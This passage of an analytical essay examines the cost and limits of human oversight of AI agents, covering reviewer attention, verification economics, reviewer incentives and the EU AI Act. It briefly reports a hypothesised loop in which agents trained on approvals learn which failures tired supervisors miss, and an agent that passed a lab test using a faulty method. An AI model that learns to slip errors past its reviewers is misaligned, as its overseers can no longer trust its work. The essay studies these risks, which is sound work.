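| Waits included | Claude: share of time spent waiting | Codex: share of time spent waiting |
|---|---|---|
| All | 90% | 94% |
| Up to one hour | 51% | 58% |
| Up to five minutes | 20% | 19% |

The same sessions can therefore show agents waiting nearly all the time or a fifth of it, depending on whether long gaps are counted. If Anthropic's 80% includes every gap, and its employees' waits follow a similar pattern, excluding gaps of more than an hour would lower the figure to about 30%. If the 80% already excludes long gaps, agents spend most of the working day waiting for someone.

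An agent's waiting time can be useful, because TraceLab's definition includes the time that the person spends reading the agent's work and deciding what to say next. If the developer takes 20 minutes to review the new checkout, those 20 minutes count as waiting time. A company could therefore cut its agents' waiting time by having people check less.

Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A waiting agent is a problem if it holds up something valuable or if several agents need the same person at once. Otherwise, an agent can sit idle overnight with little harm to anyone.

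### 424 hours of reading a week

The estimates of reading time are stronger evidence that attention is scarce. Wilmers and colleagues converted the output of employees' interactive sessions into words and assumed that people read 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the results by department:

| Department | Hours needed to read a week's agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
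| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

Reading the output would take 424 hours, but a week has only 168, so an engineer who read day and night would get through about 40% of it. The output is about 6.4 million words, and much of it is presumably code, commands and intermediate notes that nobody would want to read in full. But checking work requires at least reading it, and people read unfamiliar code more slowly than ordinary prose. The estimates rule out any division of work in which engineers read everything, though they don't show how much engineers need to read.

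So far, there is little sign that the unread code is worse. According to Park's summary, the study compared agents' code with code that the same person wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the company's software. The two were equally likely to be deleted or reversed later. The comparison is careful, but it can miss faults that nobody has noticed. If an agent's code rounds refunds wrongly and no one reads it, the error may last longer than one that a person would have spotted while writing the code.

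### Managing the managers

Some of the effort that agents save goes into what Wilmers and colleagues call meta-work, which includes writing instructions for agents to reuse, planning and reviewing the work of other agents, and building dashboards to monitor them. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions and reached 29% in the infrastructure group.

These are shares of sessions, not working time. A model classified a sample of 2,000 one-line summaries of conversations with Claude, so the measure captures only management that people do with Claude's help. It leaves out time an engineer spends reading an agent's code or deciding which agent to attend to next without Claude. The share of effort that goes to supervising agents could be much larger than 22%, or could have grown at a different rate.

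One employee told the researchers about "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". Another, whom Hochstein quotes, complained that an agent with a trivial request sounds just as alarmed as one with an emergency, like a child who wants a juice box opened and a child who has "sliced their finger and is bleeding". As in Tong's warehouse, the supervisor learns very little from a request that sounds the same whatever the danger. Hochstein connects the problem to an older argument in automation research that a machine can be a good teammate only if it has some model of what the people around it know and are trying to do.

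Employees have responded by assigning some of the coordination to additional agents. One agent sorts requests from the others, and some agents review other agents' output. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that the best order for answering questions depends on the whole queue, which an individual agent can't see.

People also spend more time coordinating with each other. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago. Part of the increase comes from the company's growth, but meeting time rose by 16% even among technical staff who don't manage anyone. If agents carry out more of the work, people may have more decisions to settle with one another.

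Anthropic may not be typical, because its staff build the agents they use and the company roughly tripled in size within a year. It also has an interest in showing that its products change how people work, and it has not released the underlying data. Still, the study suggests a longer-term problem, because junior employees fell from 27% to 9% of new technical hires. Managers now look more for judgement and the ability to work independently. Hochstein asks where experienced engineers will come from if companies stop hiring beginners. Bainbridge worried that individual operators would lose their skills, and Hochstein's question extends that worry to a whole profession.

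Evidence from other workplaces is less detailed and comes mostly from surveys. In March 2026, *Harvard Business Review* published a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers by researchers from Boston Consulting Group, a firm that advises companies on adopting AI, and the University of California, Riverside. Among those who used AI at work, 14% said they had experienced "brain fry", or mental fatigue from using or overseeing more AI than they could handle. People whose work required a lot of AI oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue than those whose work required little. The survey can't establish that overseeing AI caused the fatigue, because workers described their own fatigue at a single point in time, and demanding jobs may cause both more fatigue and more use of AI.

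### How experienced developers supervise

Usage records show when people step in but not what they are trying to do. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents professionally. Twelve used them every day, and 13 had been programming for at least seven years.

The developers did four kinds of oversight work. They set limits and supplied standing instructions before writing a prompt, then worked out a plan with the agent before it acted. They monitored the agent as it worked and reviewed the result. Research on oversight has mostly concentrated on monitoring and review. Counts of approvals and interruptions also leave out the earlier work, because a developer who blocks an agent from the tax module in advance has no need to interrupt it there. A supervisor who seems inactive during a run may have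 done most of her work beforehand.

Reviewing the code was one of the main difficulties, and some developers dealt with it by treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. That is sensible when a complete review would take longer than writing the code by hand. But this shortcut is only as reliable as the tests, and it would miss the silent defects described in *Looks Fine to Me*.

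The interviews were exploratory and can't show how common each practice is. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, because people at other companies were often reluctant to talk about confidential work. The researchers also chose experienced users, reasoning that whatever is hard for them will probably be harder for others.

### A right answer from the wrong method

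Scientists have another reason to examine how an agent works, because a result's credibility depends partly on the method. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, Passi and Singh describe fieldwork with a team of biologists and computer scientists who test agents on ordinary laboratory tasks. The team runs each agent under fixed conditions, then examines its output and logs.

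In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. The correct method is to average each fly's speed and then average those results across the group. The agent instead used a single fly to represent all of them, but its final numbers fell within the permitted margin, so it passed. The researchers found the mistake only when they went through the agent's steps.

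An agent can get the right answer with a faulty method. In an invented example, an agent asked for the average speed of three flies reports the speed of the middle one. If the flies move at 10, 14 and 18 millimetres per second, the average is 14 and the agent is right. If the speeds in the next experiment are 10, 14 and 30, the average is 18, but the agent still reports 14. A supervisor who had checked only the first result would have had good reason to trust the second.

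Reading every step isn't a realistic remedy. Passi and Singh cite a test in which a system of five agents had to find the westernmost and easternmost birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about 29 minutes to read at the pace assumed above, probably longer than most people would need to look up the answer themselves.

The lead researcher on the project, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, had found a faster check for another task, in which the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. Ryo plotted the positions of the left and right front legs over two seconds. He knew that a walking fly alternates its legs, so he could see at a glance that something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis if the two lines didn't rise and fall in turn.

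The plot doesn't reveal every error. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that moves data between them without adjusting will shift every label by one video frame. The lines in the plot still alternate, and the program runs without errors. A quick check has to be designed for a particular kind of failure, which someone must think of first.

The team also disagreed about how much to tell the agent at the start. A detailed prompt could supply so much of the method that the agent's success would reveal little about its ability. A short one left the agent to make its own assumptions, which exposed its misunderstandings. In a small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt, which is consistent with Loosmore's conservation argument. But the detailed prompt led the agent to produce more text, which Ryo had not expected, so more planning by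 the person doesn't always reduce the agent's work.

Passi and Singh argue that users can't oversee an agent unless they know what it can do, can see what it is doing and have the means to control it. A pause button, for example, is of little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. Like Mitchell and colleagues, they want the companies that build and deploy agents to provide these conditions. The cases best support the point about visibility. They provide less evidence about watching agents live, since the team examined its agents' work afterwards, and a team whose job is to find faults in agents will look harder than most users. Passi also co-wrote the developer interviews and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, so the three works don't independently confirm one another.

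### When a robotaxi asks for help

Robotaxis are a more mature example of a machine that decides when to call a person. When a Waymo car meets a situation it can't interpret, such as an unusual road closure, it can send a question to a remote assistant. The assistant looks at the car's camera feeds and answers the question or suggests a path. The car's software stays in control of the driving and can reject the advice.

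In February 2026, Waymo told US Senator Ed Markey that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Not every car is on the road at once, so the number of cars driving per assistant is lower.

Figures on how often cars need help are older. In November 2023, Kyle Vogt, then head of General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise, said its cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time in complex city driving. By the fan-out formula, one person could serve roughly 25 to 50 such cars if no two needed help at the same time. Cruise, which has since closed its robotaxi service, had one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. The spare capacity makes sense, because requests come in clusters and a car stopped waiting for help can block a street.

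Vogt also said that cars often requested help before it was certain they needed it, and that many resolved the problem before the assistant looked at it. Requesting help early shortens the wait when a car needs it, but adds unnecessary requests.

These ratios would be harder to reach safely with coding agents. A person assisting a robotaxi can usually understand the problem from a few camera views and answer in seconds, without reviewing the rest of the journey. When the shop's agent asks about refunds, the developer may first have to recall how the accounts work, and she still has to review the checkout after the agent finishes. The number of assistants per car counts only the people who answer requests for help, not the engineers who test the driving software and investigate its mistakes. Those engineers do most of the work that corresponds to the developer's review.

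## What human review costs, and how the cost changes as agents multiply

A company can run its agents with very few people on call, as the robotaxi operators do, and still spend a lot on people who check the agents' work. The verification cost of a piece of work is the time or money needed to establish that it is acceptable. For many jobs, this cost is already far higher than the cost of running the agent.

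### Try the model, then fix it yourself

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains one of the few estimates of verification cost across many kinds of office work. The researchers collected tasks from experienced professionals in 44 occupations and had other experts judge unlabelled work by models and people. They estimated costs for 220 of the tasks. Doing a task took a professional 404 minutes on average, worth $361 at the occupation's median wage. Reviewing a model's attempt took an expert 109 minutes on average, worth $86.

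The method assumes that an expert lets the model try, reviews the result, and does the task by hand if the result isn't good enough. The expected cost per task is then:

*cost = model's run + review + (1 − w) × doing the task by hand*

Here *w* is the share of attempts that experts preferred to the human version. For GPT-5, *w* was 39% and a run cost about 76 cents. The expected cost was therefore $0.76 + $86 + (61% × $361), or about $307, 15% less than having the professional do the task from the start. If GPT-5 had been free, the saving would have been only 76 cents larger.

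The expert could instead keep asking for new attempts until one is good enough. If every attempt has the same chance *w* of being good enough, she needs 1/*w* attempts on average and pays for a run and a review each time. The table converts the published results into approximate dollars, for comparison with the $361 cost of the professional working alone.

| Model | Attempts preferred to the human's | Model's run | One attempt, then by hand | New attempts until one is good enough |
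|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | $0.07 | $402 | $689 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | $0.29 | $342 | $297 |
| o3 | 35.2% | $0.75 | $321 | $246 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | $0.76 | $307 | $222 |

GPT-4o cost about a five-thousandth as much as the professional, but using it made the job more expensive because experts spent $86 on each review and rejected most of the work. By this formula, a single attempt saves money only if the model wins at least 24% of the time. A model that always won would bring the cost down to $87, and only cheaper review could lower it further.

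These models are now old, and the formula probably overstated the cost of using them, because it assumes that the professional redoes every attempt that lost the comparison. When other experts rated a sample of GPT-5's losing attempts, the most common verdict was that the work was acceptable but the human's was better. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If an employer accepted the other losing attempts, the expected cost would fall from $307 to about $151.

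Other simplifications make the models look better than they were. The tasks came with complete instructions, so the formula leaves out the planning time that Loosmore's leverage ratio includes. GPT-5 did worse when the instructions were less than half as long. The formula also ignores the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which made up about 3% of GPT-5's failures, or nearly 2% of all its attempts. If reviewers missed a fifth of these mistakes and each missed one did more than about $15,000 of damage, the $54 saving per task would disappear.

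The 109 minutes only approximates how long a supervisor's review would take. The graders compared at least two versions of the work, which takes longer than reading one. But a supervisor may need extra time because she has no finished human version to compare with and is responsible for the result.

At these prices, it was worth having the model put in extra effort. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its work thoroughly, experts preferred its work 5 percentage points more often. By the formula, that avoids about $18 of rework per task, so the instruction would save money even if it made each run 20 times as expensive.

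Current models still need review on work like this. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested six models on its own work tasks, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met its standard for an employee, according to *Our latest work*, the group's list of publications.

### How long developers spend reviewing

Direct measurements of review time in software are scarce. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers do some tasks with AI tools and some without. They took 19% longer with the tools and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output. Those tools are long out of date. The developers also worked on one issue at a time, so the trial didn't measure what happens when people run several agents.

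In February 2026, METR tried a cheaper method on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the work that succeeded, and METR divided this by the time the person had spent. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times.

METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain because the language model's estimates were usually longer than people's, and because staff sometimes used Claude for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. In a sample of eight code changes by one person, such jobs made up about 47% of the estimated time.

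How METR counted people's time matters more for the cost of review. METR added up the ten-minute windows in which someone typed at least one message. Suppose the developer at the online shop sends a message at 10:05, reads the agent's work, and replies at 10:45. METR would count two windows, or 20 minutes, though she spent 40. Someone who reads carefully and types little therefore appears to save more time than she does. The count can also be too high, because one short message counts as ten minutes.

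The person with the largest savings averaged at least 2.3 agents running at once, not counting subagents, while the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. METR can't tell whether the extra agents caused the savings, or whether the extra work was worth as much.

More output from agents can also lengthen review queues. Jarmak assumes that large organisations were already short of review capacity before agents arrived. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, reported in 2025 that developers on teams with heavy AI use merged 98% more code changes and that reviews on those teams took 91% longer. The teams chose how much AI to use, so other differences between them may explain part of these increases.

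A small increase in output can cause a long wait when reviewers are already busy. Suppose a team can review an average of ten changes a day, and arrival times and review times vary randomly. If an average of eight changes arrive each day, then in a standard queueing model each takes half a day on average from submission to the end of its review. If nine and a half arrive, each takes two days. Above ten, the queue keeps growing until reviewers work faster, check less or receive fewer changes.

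### What a cheaper agent saves

Companies can afford to run more agents partly because the price of AI is falling fast. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Some prices have fallen much faster. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give the example of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science, which cost 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents within 18 months. Estimates also depend heavily on the test, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites annual falls ranging from about threefold to a thousandfold.

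A lower price for AI makes little difference to the cost of a job that a person still has to review. Suppose an agent's run costs $1 and a reviewer who costs $90 an hour spends 20 minutes checking the result. The job costs $31. If the price of the run falls 13-fold, to about 8 cents, the job costs $30.08, a saving of 3%.

Suppose instead that the price stays the same, but the agent does another $3 worth of testing and preparing evidence, which cuts the review to 12 minutes. The job then costs $22, with $4 for the agent and $18 for the review, a net saving of $9. The extra work saves money if it shortens the review by more than two minutes. If the price fell 13-fold, the same work would cost 23 cents and would save money if it shortened the review by more than about nine seconds. Lower prices therefore help the supervisor mainly by making it cheap for agents to do more of the checking.

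This assumes that the shorter review is good enough. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a display could speed up checking and raise people's confidence without making them more accurate. Suppose 5% of runs contain a mistake and the 20-minute review catches 80% of them. If a mistake costs $500, the 12-minute review is still better if it catches more than 44%. If a mistake costs $5,000, the 12-minute review has to catch more than 76%.

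Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion AI agents in the near future, assuming they run on cheap models. If each agent's work took 20 minutes a day to review, reviewing it all would occupy about 83 million people full time. Epoch AI also estimates that the computing capacity available for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If agents' output grew at the same rate while people reviewed the same amount of work as before, the share they reviewed would fall by 78% in a year.

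### Longer jobs

Agents' jobs are getting longer. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

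In GDPval, a review took 27% as long as the task. At that rate, a 27-hour job needs more than seven hours of review. If the agent also fails half the time, GDPval's formula adds an average of 13.5 hours for redoing its failures, so the supervisor spends about 21 hours on a job she could have done herself in 27. The saving is 23%, and it would be the same for a 270-hour job if the agent's horizon were 270 hours.

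A longer horizon therefore saves more human time on jobs that the agent could already do in half its attempts, because the agent now fails at them less often. If it succeeded at the 27-hour job nine times in ten, the person would spend about ten hours on the job, over seven of them on review. As agents become more reliable, review makes up more of the remaining human work.

Nobody knows whether review takes a constant share of the time as jobs get longer. Mitchell and colleagues argue that testing agents thoroughly before use is also much more expensive when they take many steps, so most organisations can't rely on such tests to replace supervision. But a task with an automatic check may need hardly any human review.

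Agents have improved fastest on tasks whose results are easy to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes two tests that required more judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The work that is hardest for agents therefore often takes the most effort to check.

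### Why companies use work that nobody has checked

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build an economic theory on the difference between the cost to automate a task by having an agent do it and the cost to verify the result. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work.) The cost to automate falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify depends on people's time and experience, and on how long the consequences take to become clear. They argue that chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code spread first because people could check the results in seconds.

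They divide work into four zones, shown here with invented examples.

| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone: converting prices, with tests for every currency | Runaway risk zone: rewriting a company's entire accounting system |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone: fitting a kitchen | Pure tacit zone: deciding whom to trust in a long business partnership |

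The cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of verifying it, so Catalini and colleagues expect more work to move into the runaway risk zone. They also argue that companies will often find it profitable to use that work without verifying it.

A company may skip a worthwhile review if other people bear most of the damage from mistakes. Suppose 5% of an agent's runs contain a mistake that does $1,000 of damage, and a $30 review catches 80% of these mistakes. Each review prevents $40 of damage on average, so it is worth doing. But if the company bears only a fifth of the damage and its customers bear the rest, the review saves the company $8 and costs it $30. Competition adds pressure to skip the review. If the agent costs $1 per job, a rival that doesn't review its work spends $1 instead of $31. As agents get cheaper, it becomes worthwhile to give them more jobs, and customers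 bear most of the damage from those too.

Using unchecked work isn't always a mistake. If each error did only $500 of damage, as in the earlier checkout example, the company should skip the review even if it had to pay for all the damage itself. The problem is that a company bearing a fifth of the losses skips the review in both cases.

Catalini and colleagues also expect fewer people to be able to verify work, because agents take over the routine jobs that beginners learn from and AI companies can train models on what experts write down. The loss of routine jobs would fit the fall in junior hiring at Anthropic, though one company's hiring can have many causes.

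### Whether checking has to stay human

The theory depends on human time continuing to limit verification. Catalini and colleagues reject using AI to check AI as a way around this limit, because the two may share blind spots and so create false confidence. If one critic misses 20% of errors and a second independently misses 20%, only 4% get past both. If both miss the same errors, 20% get through, and the company may wrongly believe the figure is 4%. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) also suggests that AI agents' errors may be more correlated than people's.

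Machine checking is still useful, though shared blind spots make it less valuable. Critics that cost a few cents have already improved agents' work, and human checkers make mistakes too. In GDPval, two human experts agreed on which piece of work was better 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. Each comparison took an expert over an hour, and the grader was faster and cheaper. Patwardhan and colleagues still don't consider it a full substitute for the experts.

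Adding a person to an AI system can even make the result worse. *An Economy of AI Agents* cites an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky in which the AI worked better alone than combined with people, though the task was fact-checking, which is narrower than reviewing a new checkout.

Catalini and colleagues argue that human verification strictly caps the value of agents' work. If so, a company whose engineers leave most of that work unread should soon stop benefiting from more of it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. This is only weak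 evidence against the cap, because METR measured how fast models improved, and undetected mistakes may take years to cause harm.

The cost of verification will probably change at different rates for different kinds of work. Where a test can settle whether the result is right, checking may get cheaper almost as fast as computing does. A developer's decision about which exchange rate a shop should use for refunds won't get cheaper in the same way, because it depends on what the shop's owners want.

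### Paying people to look for rare mistakes

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 74% depended mainly on human evaluation. The organisations that run those systems have to get their reviewers to check carefully, which becomes harder as the AI improves.

Knowledge at Wharton explains that reviewers of a reliable system spend nearly all their effort on work that turns out to be correct, so an employer has to pay them more and more to keep looking. Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) gives a general mathematical version, in which the employer can't see how hard the reviewer tries and pays according to whether the finished work is right.

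Suppose that checking an item takes effort worth $2 to the reviewer and always reveals any mistake, and that the employer pays a bonus for each correct item. A reviewer who accepts everything unread loses the bonus only when the AI was wrong, so checking raises her expected pay by the bonus multiplied by the AI's error rate. That increase has to be at least $2 per item for checking to be worth her effort.

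| AI's error rate | Smallest bonus that makes checking worthwhile for her | Loss that checking prevents, if a mistake costs $500 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 | $50 |
| 1% | $200 | $5 |
| 0.1% | $2,000 | $0.50 |

At a 1% error rate, $2 of effort prevents $5 of expected losses, so the check is worth doing. But the employer would have to pay $200 per item to get a reviewer to do it, and would do better to let the mistakes through. At a 10% error rate, paying for the check is worthwhile. An employer may therefore rationally prefer a less reliable system because it keeps reviewers working.

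Yin and colleagues prove that no payment rule based only on the accuracy of the finished work avoids the problem, though a more complicated rule might soften it. When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, the pay required under a simple bonus rises a hundredfold. If the reviewer doesn't mind risk, the minimum pay they prove necessary under any possible rule only triples.

The result also depends on the employer being unable to fine the reviewer. A $200 fine for each missed mistake would give the reviewer the same incentive as a $200 bonus, and at a 1% error rate a careful reviewer would rarely pay it. Few employees would accept such a contract, but the risk of losing a good reputation may have a similar effect. Reviewers who care about their work also need less incentive than those in the model.

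An experiment with recruiters is consistent with the model. *Human-AI collaboration*, by Collins, describes how Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI systems of different quality to help them assess résumés. Those with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly. Those with the worse AI stayed more alert and improved with practice. Complacency could explain this as well as financial incentives do, since people neglect to check reliable systems even when nobody has offered them a bonus.

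Planted mistakes offer a much cheaper incentive. Yin and colleagues propose having the AI deliberately answer a small share of items wrong and paying the reviewer a bonus for each one she corrects. If the employer plants mistakes in 5% of the items and pays $40 for each correction, a careful reviewer earns an average of $2 an item, enough to cover her effort. That amount stays the same however rare the AI's real mistakes become. The planted mistakes have to look real, or reviewers will learn to spot them and ignore everything else, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's past mistakes.

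Even this doesn't justify checking everything if the AI is reliable enough. At a 0.1% error rate, a $2 check prevents only 50 cents of losses on average. The employer then needs to know which items to check, which is easier if the AI's weaknesses are predictable.

Suppose an agent makes ten mistakes in 1,000 items. If the mistakes could be anywhere, a reviewer has to check all 1,000 items to find them, which takes $2,000 worth of effort. If all ten are among the 50 items that involve refunds, she only has to check those, which takes $100 worth. Because 20% of those 50 items contain mistakes, a $10 bonus for catching a mistake would be enough to make her check, compared with $200 when the mistakes are spread evenly. Knowledge at Wharton therefore advises companies to prefer AI that is strong at some tasks and weak at others, in ways people can recognise, over AI that is equally reliable at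 everything.

Two systems with similar overall accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's output and 29.6% of the other's. At $30 a review, the difference comes to $2,880 for every 1,000 items. The most likely explanation is that the system needing less review gave a better indication of which of its answers were wrong.

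### Keeping reviewers in practice

Reviewers also need to stay good at the work they review. *The Institutional Window* (2026) gives a formula for the share of cases that people have to work on themselves to keep their skills from fading:

*share = rate of forgetting / (rate of learning × AI's failure rate + rate of forgetting)*

In this model, people learn mainly by dealing with the AI's failures, so they learn less when the AI is more reliable. Suppose the rate of learning is ten times the rate of forgetting. If the AI fails in 10% of cases, people have to do half the cases themselves, and if it fails in 1%, they have to do 91%. The result would disappear only if people learned as much from checking a correct answer as from diagnosing a failure.

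Practice on that scale would cancel most of the savings from delegation. At GDPval's average costs, a flawless model would reduce the cost of a task from $361 to $87. If people still did 91% of the tasks by hand to stay in practice, the average cost per task would be about $336.

The formula probably exaggerates the problem for a company with many agents, because it makes the amount of practice grow with the number of cases. If people instead keep their skills by practising regularly, a reviewer might need to do the work by hand one day a week, however many agents the company runs. The company would then pay for five days to get four days of review, raising the cost of an hour of review from $90 to $112.50. The 12-minute review would cost $22.50 instead of $18.

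## Who is assigned the work and the blame by law and in policy proposals

An employer will pay for that practice only if it gains from careful review or if someone can force it to pay. Laws and contracts partly determine whether either condition holds, because they assign who must supply the means of oversight, who must do the overseeing, and who bears the loss when oversight fails.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

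The European Union's AI Act divides oversight duties between providers, which develop an AI system and put it on the market, and deployers, which use it in their work. These duties apply to high-risk systems, including those for hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions that cover what the system can do, its known limits and how people should oversee it. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it runs. The provider can build the necessary measures into the product or specify measures for the deployer to carry out, so it can legally pass some of the work to its customer.

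Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must stop using the system and tell the provider.

The provider and deployer must make it possible for the person assigned to oversee the system to understand its limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. These are not the person's own duties, and the fines for failing to make them possible, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, fall on the organisations.

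The Act sets no general limit on how many systems one person may oversee and no minimum share of errors that person must catch. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but rarely consider whether anyone can do it at each decision. A company with one trained supervisor for 20 systems might therefore comply on paper, although a regulator could argue that such oversight isn't effective.

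None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery, according to the trade association Leaseurope. The Slovenian regulator AKOS notes in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* that the amendment keeps the Act's risk-based approach and mainly changes deadlines.

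### One agent, two legal positions

Whether the high-risk rules cover a general-purpose agent depends on what people use it for. They don't cover the online shop's coding agent when it rewrites the checkout, but they probably would if the shop asked the same agent to rank job applicants.

The shop might then have many more duties than a deployer. Under Article 25, a company that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose its provider didn't intend becomes the system's provider. The shop would have to document the limits of a model it didn't build. The original provider normally has to help, but not if it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses, so one sentence in its terms can leave the shop with most of the work. The Act has separate rules for makers of general-purpose models, but they cover matters such as documentation, copyright and severe risks, and don't require anyone to supervise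 a particular task.

Even where Article 14 applies, it suits agents badly. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, point out that its model of oversight comes from systems in which a person can step in at identifiable moments. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. She gains little from the agent if she approves each reply, but if she looks only at overall patterns, she may learn about a breach of confidence after the harm is done.

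### Terms that tell the user to check

Outside high-risk uses, contracts often determine who does the checking, and the companies that sell AI write most of them. OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use required users to evaluate output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate, before using or sharing it. In its 2025 consumer terms, Anthropic told users not to rely on Claude's outputs or actions without independently confirming their accuracy. Mitchell and colleagues also cite several chat products that warn users of mistakes and recommend checking, including the Claude website as of May 2026.

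This is partly reasonable, because the user knows what she wanted and the company doesn't. But an engineer at Anthropic would need 424 hours to read one week of agent output, so nobody can fully comply with such a term. In practice, it mainly determines who bears the loss. OpenAI's 2024 terms also capped its liability at the greater of $100 and what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240, unless consumer law gave her more.

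Users who agree to check an agent's work also need a point at which they can intervene. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers, to see which controls they clearly described. Forty described how the agent uses tools, and 37 described records of its actions. Only six made clear where a person or a rule could stop the agent before it acted. Four described a check independent of the agent, two described how to recover from a mistake, and one described how somebody could challenge an action.

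Shi and DiFranzo conclude that detailed records can displace accountability, because users must then prove an error when it is too late to prevent it. A request for confirmation is of little use once the payment has gone through. People who never used the agent may be even worse off. For example, a passenger whose booking is cancelled by someone else's agent may have no record of the action and nobody to ask for a correction.

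The counts are weaker evidence about products than they look, because research papers often have no reason to describe a complaints procedure and companies may have controls they don't publish. Shi and DiFranzo limit their claim to what is publicly visible.

### How overseeing can wear down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that oversight falls mostly on users and wears down their ability to do it. They start from the user's double role. The developer at the shop wants a working checkout, but she has to judge each action as an expert, foresee its consequences and keep track of the agent's plan. The agent's suggestions also influence her before she has formed her own view.

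Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies often train agents on signals such as whether users approve the work. If a tired supervisor approves a confident summary that is easy to skim, training makes such summaries more common. The next supervisor then has less to go on, so she too approves without much thought. An agent might learn which failures people tend to miss. All of this could happen without anyone at the company intending it. Each step is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present the whole loop as a risk and don't show it happening in a deployed agent.

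Their replies to the objections noted earlier differ in strength. They answer the claim that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by pointing out that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions. The difference is real, but Anthropic's experienced users did change their habits, approving less and interrupting more, so some adaptation is clearly possible, though it may not be enough.

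They reject the claim that better tools will solve the problem, arguing that explanations depend on the same attention that agents exhaust and that no display can make up for a long shift. They also reject the claim that better-aligned AI will make vigilance unnecessary because, they say, agents will always meet situations nobody foresaw, and training on human approval passes the approvers' lapses on to the agents.

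Claude Code's auto mode blocked far more of the dangerous commands than human approvers did, which is harder for Mitchell and colleagues to reconcile with their position. Breaks and better screens might have narrowed the gap, but probably wouldn't have closed it. It may help more to take decisions like these away from people, so that they can focus on decisions that depend on what they want. Mitchell and colleagues accept part of this, since they favour machine checks for whatever needs no judgement.

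### Who would pay for the remedies

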